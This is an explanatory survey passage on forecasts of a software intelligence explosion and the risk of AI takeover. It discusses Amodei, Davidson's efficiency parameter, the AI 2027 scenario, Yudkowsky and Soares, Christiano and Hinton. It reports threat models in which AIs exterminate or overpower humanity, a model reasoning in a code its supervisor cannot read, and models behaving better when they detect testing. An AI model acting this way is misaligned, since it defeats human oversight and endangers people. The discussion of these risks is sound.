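In his main argument, Amodei borrowed the economist's idea of marginal returns and asked what else limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time, some data don't exist yet, people and laws slow things down, and physics forbids some results. Some systems are also chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three mutually attracting bodies only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. He concluded that AI might fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten.

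That is a tenfold speed-up from a workforce equivalent to at least tens of millions of brilliant people. Max More and Kevin Kelly had used the same obstacles to argue against a singularity, and Narayanan and Kapoor used similar ones to argue that AI will spread slowly. Amodei accepts the obstacles and still expects a transformation. But the factor of ten is his judgement, and he also expects the geniuses to get around some of the delays, for example by designing better experiments.

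In his successor essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine the country as fifty million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. A security adviser would want to know the country's intentions. Amodei rejects the argument that such systems will inevitably seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He thinks this argument assumes that a model consistently pursues one narrow goal, while real models seem to have absorbed many humanlike motives and personalities from their training. He still worries, because a psychologically complicated system could go wrong in odd ways that a simple theory would not predict. He therefore argues for precautions on the grounds that the machines' goals are unknown. Later in 2026, he called for the leading companies to coordinate on slowing down.

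### How far software alone could go

Good's explosion depended on machines improving their own design. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has tried to estimate how far such improvement could go without new chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that in many models this depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

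Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles again after total research has grown by a factor of only √2, or 1.41. The researchers are now working twice as fast, so this takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long as the previous doubling. In general each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

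times as long as the one before. Above *r* = 1 the intervals shrink and there is an explosion until something else stops it. Below 1 they lengthen, and the process fizzles. Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which every interval was half the last, is the extreme case where improvements never become harder to find. Hanson's objection that the easy ones go first amounts to saying that *r* is low.

A 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden took 1.2 as a central estimate for *r*, with a wide range on either side, and assumed that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reached a limit. They put the probability that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60 per cent, and the probability that it would fit in more than ten years of progress at about 20 per cent. Three years is roughly the time between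 GPT-4 and the models of early 2026. Measuring in years of recent progress avoids the meaningless phrase "a million times smarter", but nobody knows what a mind ten such years ahead could do, just as nobody could tell from a curve of prediction error whether a model could prove theorems.

The central estimate is close to the threshold, so small errors matter. Many algorithms help more when developers train larger models, so recent efficiency gains may come partly from growth in hardware, which a software-only explosion wouldn't have. Davidson gives an invented example in which a company trains a model on 10²⁵ operations one year and on 3 × 10²⁵ the next. It finds that its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, an apparent efficiency gain of 3.3 times. At the first year's scale, however, the new algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of only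 2.5. This correction lowers the estimated growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, enough to bring an *r* of 1.2 down to 0.9, at which the explosion would fizzle out. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their gains every few months, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, uses similar estimates to tell a month-by-month story about a fictional company. The company's AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress in late 2026. The company has a superhuman AI programmer by March 2027, and by September it is running 300,000 copies of a better model that thinks fifty times faster than humans. Superintelligence follows before the end of the year. In one ending the AIs exterminate humanity, and in the other people slow down development and keep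 control.

The story's speed-up for its company in late 2026 is close to METR's figure for Anthropic, although METR's figure covers progress from all causes and the story's covers only the help from AI. A match on one number after twenty months is encouraging for the forecasters but is no evidence about 2027. They themselves considered the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. They compared predicting the course of superhuman AI to predicting a third world war, but with even less history to learn from. Some of their own median estimates were also later than 2027.

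In *AI 2027*, the better model thinks in an internal code that is as unintelligible to its predecessor, which is supposed to supervise it, as the predecessor's code is to people. Lem's Golem likewise had trouble understanding Honest Annie. In *AI 2027*, though, the barrier is a format that engineers choose because it works better than written English, so they could in principle choose a different one.

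### Yudkowsky and Soares on the end and the path

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They define superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, wherever there is room to do much better. The last condition excludes problems such as noughts and crosses, where performance has a ceiling.

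The book separates easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Similarly, the book predicts that superintelligence would defeat us, but not when it will arrive or how it would win. It tells one detailed story of a takeover and warns that the real one would be different. Yudkowsky had earlier drawn the same distinction between predicting a grandmaster's moves and predicting the result of the game. This view is mostly incompatible with his 1996 insistence that superintelligence is utterly incomprehensible.

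They argue that training selects a model for its behaviour but doesn't let engineers choose its preferences. Natural selection likewise favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it produced people who like sweeteners with no calories. They conclude that a machine trained this way would end up with strange preferences, best satisfied in a world without us, and would be capable enough to create that world.

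Ice melts predictably because almost all arrangements of its molecules are melted ones, and physicists know how to count them. To be as sure about superintelligence, we would need to know that almost all the goals training might produce lead to our deaths. The argument for this is based on the strangeness of evolved preferences and the usefulness of resources, but nobody has a method for counting goals that is as well tested by experiment as the physics of heat.

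Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, may have made the most damaging objection. The book argues that humanity gets only one attempt, because mistakes with a superintelligence are fatal. Collier replied that this assumes a sudden leap in capability, a claim Yudkowsky used to defend at length but the book barely argues for. If machines improve gradually, engineers can find out what goes wrong with weaker systems and correct it in stronger ones.

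Max Harms, a researcher at the institute that Soares runs, answered that the argument doesn't depend on a leap. He argued that however gradual the rise, there will be a first system able to overpower us, and nobody can have tested methods of control on such a system beforehand. He is right that there must be a first, but whether it has to be fatal depends on how well lessons from the systems just below it carry over, and gradual progress gives people more systems to learn from. The evidence of 2026 supports both Harms and Collier a little. The break-ins during tests gave companies a warning with only modest harm, as Collier would hope, but models also behave better when they detect that they are being tested, which makes the lessons less reliable.

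### Christiano and Hinton in November 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, had long been the main opponent of Yudkowsky's view that AI would advance in sudden leaps. In 2018 he expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, which would have given people time to see the change coming. In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and described systems "much better than humans at almost everything" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If superintelligence arrived that soon, the four-year doubling would probably not come first.

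Christiano gives separate odds for a takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in his Toronto lectures that month he defined it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and anyone who wants to stop them is as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk for the next year was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told the Toronto audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September.

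These forecasts cover size and outcome but not single actions. They are judgements, as he has no record of earlier takeovers from which to calculate them, but unlike the book's thesis they leave a large chance of a different outcome. His remedy also reflects the shift from hardware to software. According to Patel's summary, he wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He also argues that training entirely inside a data centre could produce a system we would have little chance of controlling, which directly challenges Kelly's view that a mind can't get far without experiments in the world.

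Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies these systems, introduced the lectures. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports that he said superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. He compared a person in charge of such a system to a five-year-old in charge of a very tough grown-up, and added that the gap in intelligence "could be much greater". Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that he spoke of "alien beings" in an interview about a week later.

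The two images suggest different gaps. A five-year-old has language and can follow much of what an adult explains, so by Hanson's standard the child is already a general thinker, unlike Vinge's chimpanzees and goldfish. Hinton uses the child to make a point about control, for which it may not matter whether the weaker party could eventually understand. He has elsewhere mentioned one case in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, which works because of what the mother wants.

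Most of these accounts no longer discuss whether a person with unlimited time could follow a superhuman thought, a question that occupied Sullivan, Yudkowsky and Egan. What someone could work out with a notebook and a billion years matters little to people who expect the decisive events within a few years. Hardly any of these writers take up Vinge's idea that selves would merge, or his doubt that good and evil would still apply. Altman still mentions a merger of people and machines, but the others write about machines that remain separate from us. Writers still disagree, much as Hanson and Yudkowsky did, about whether improvements become harder to find, but companies now hold data that could help settle the question.
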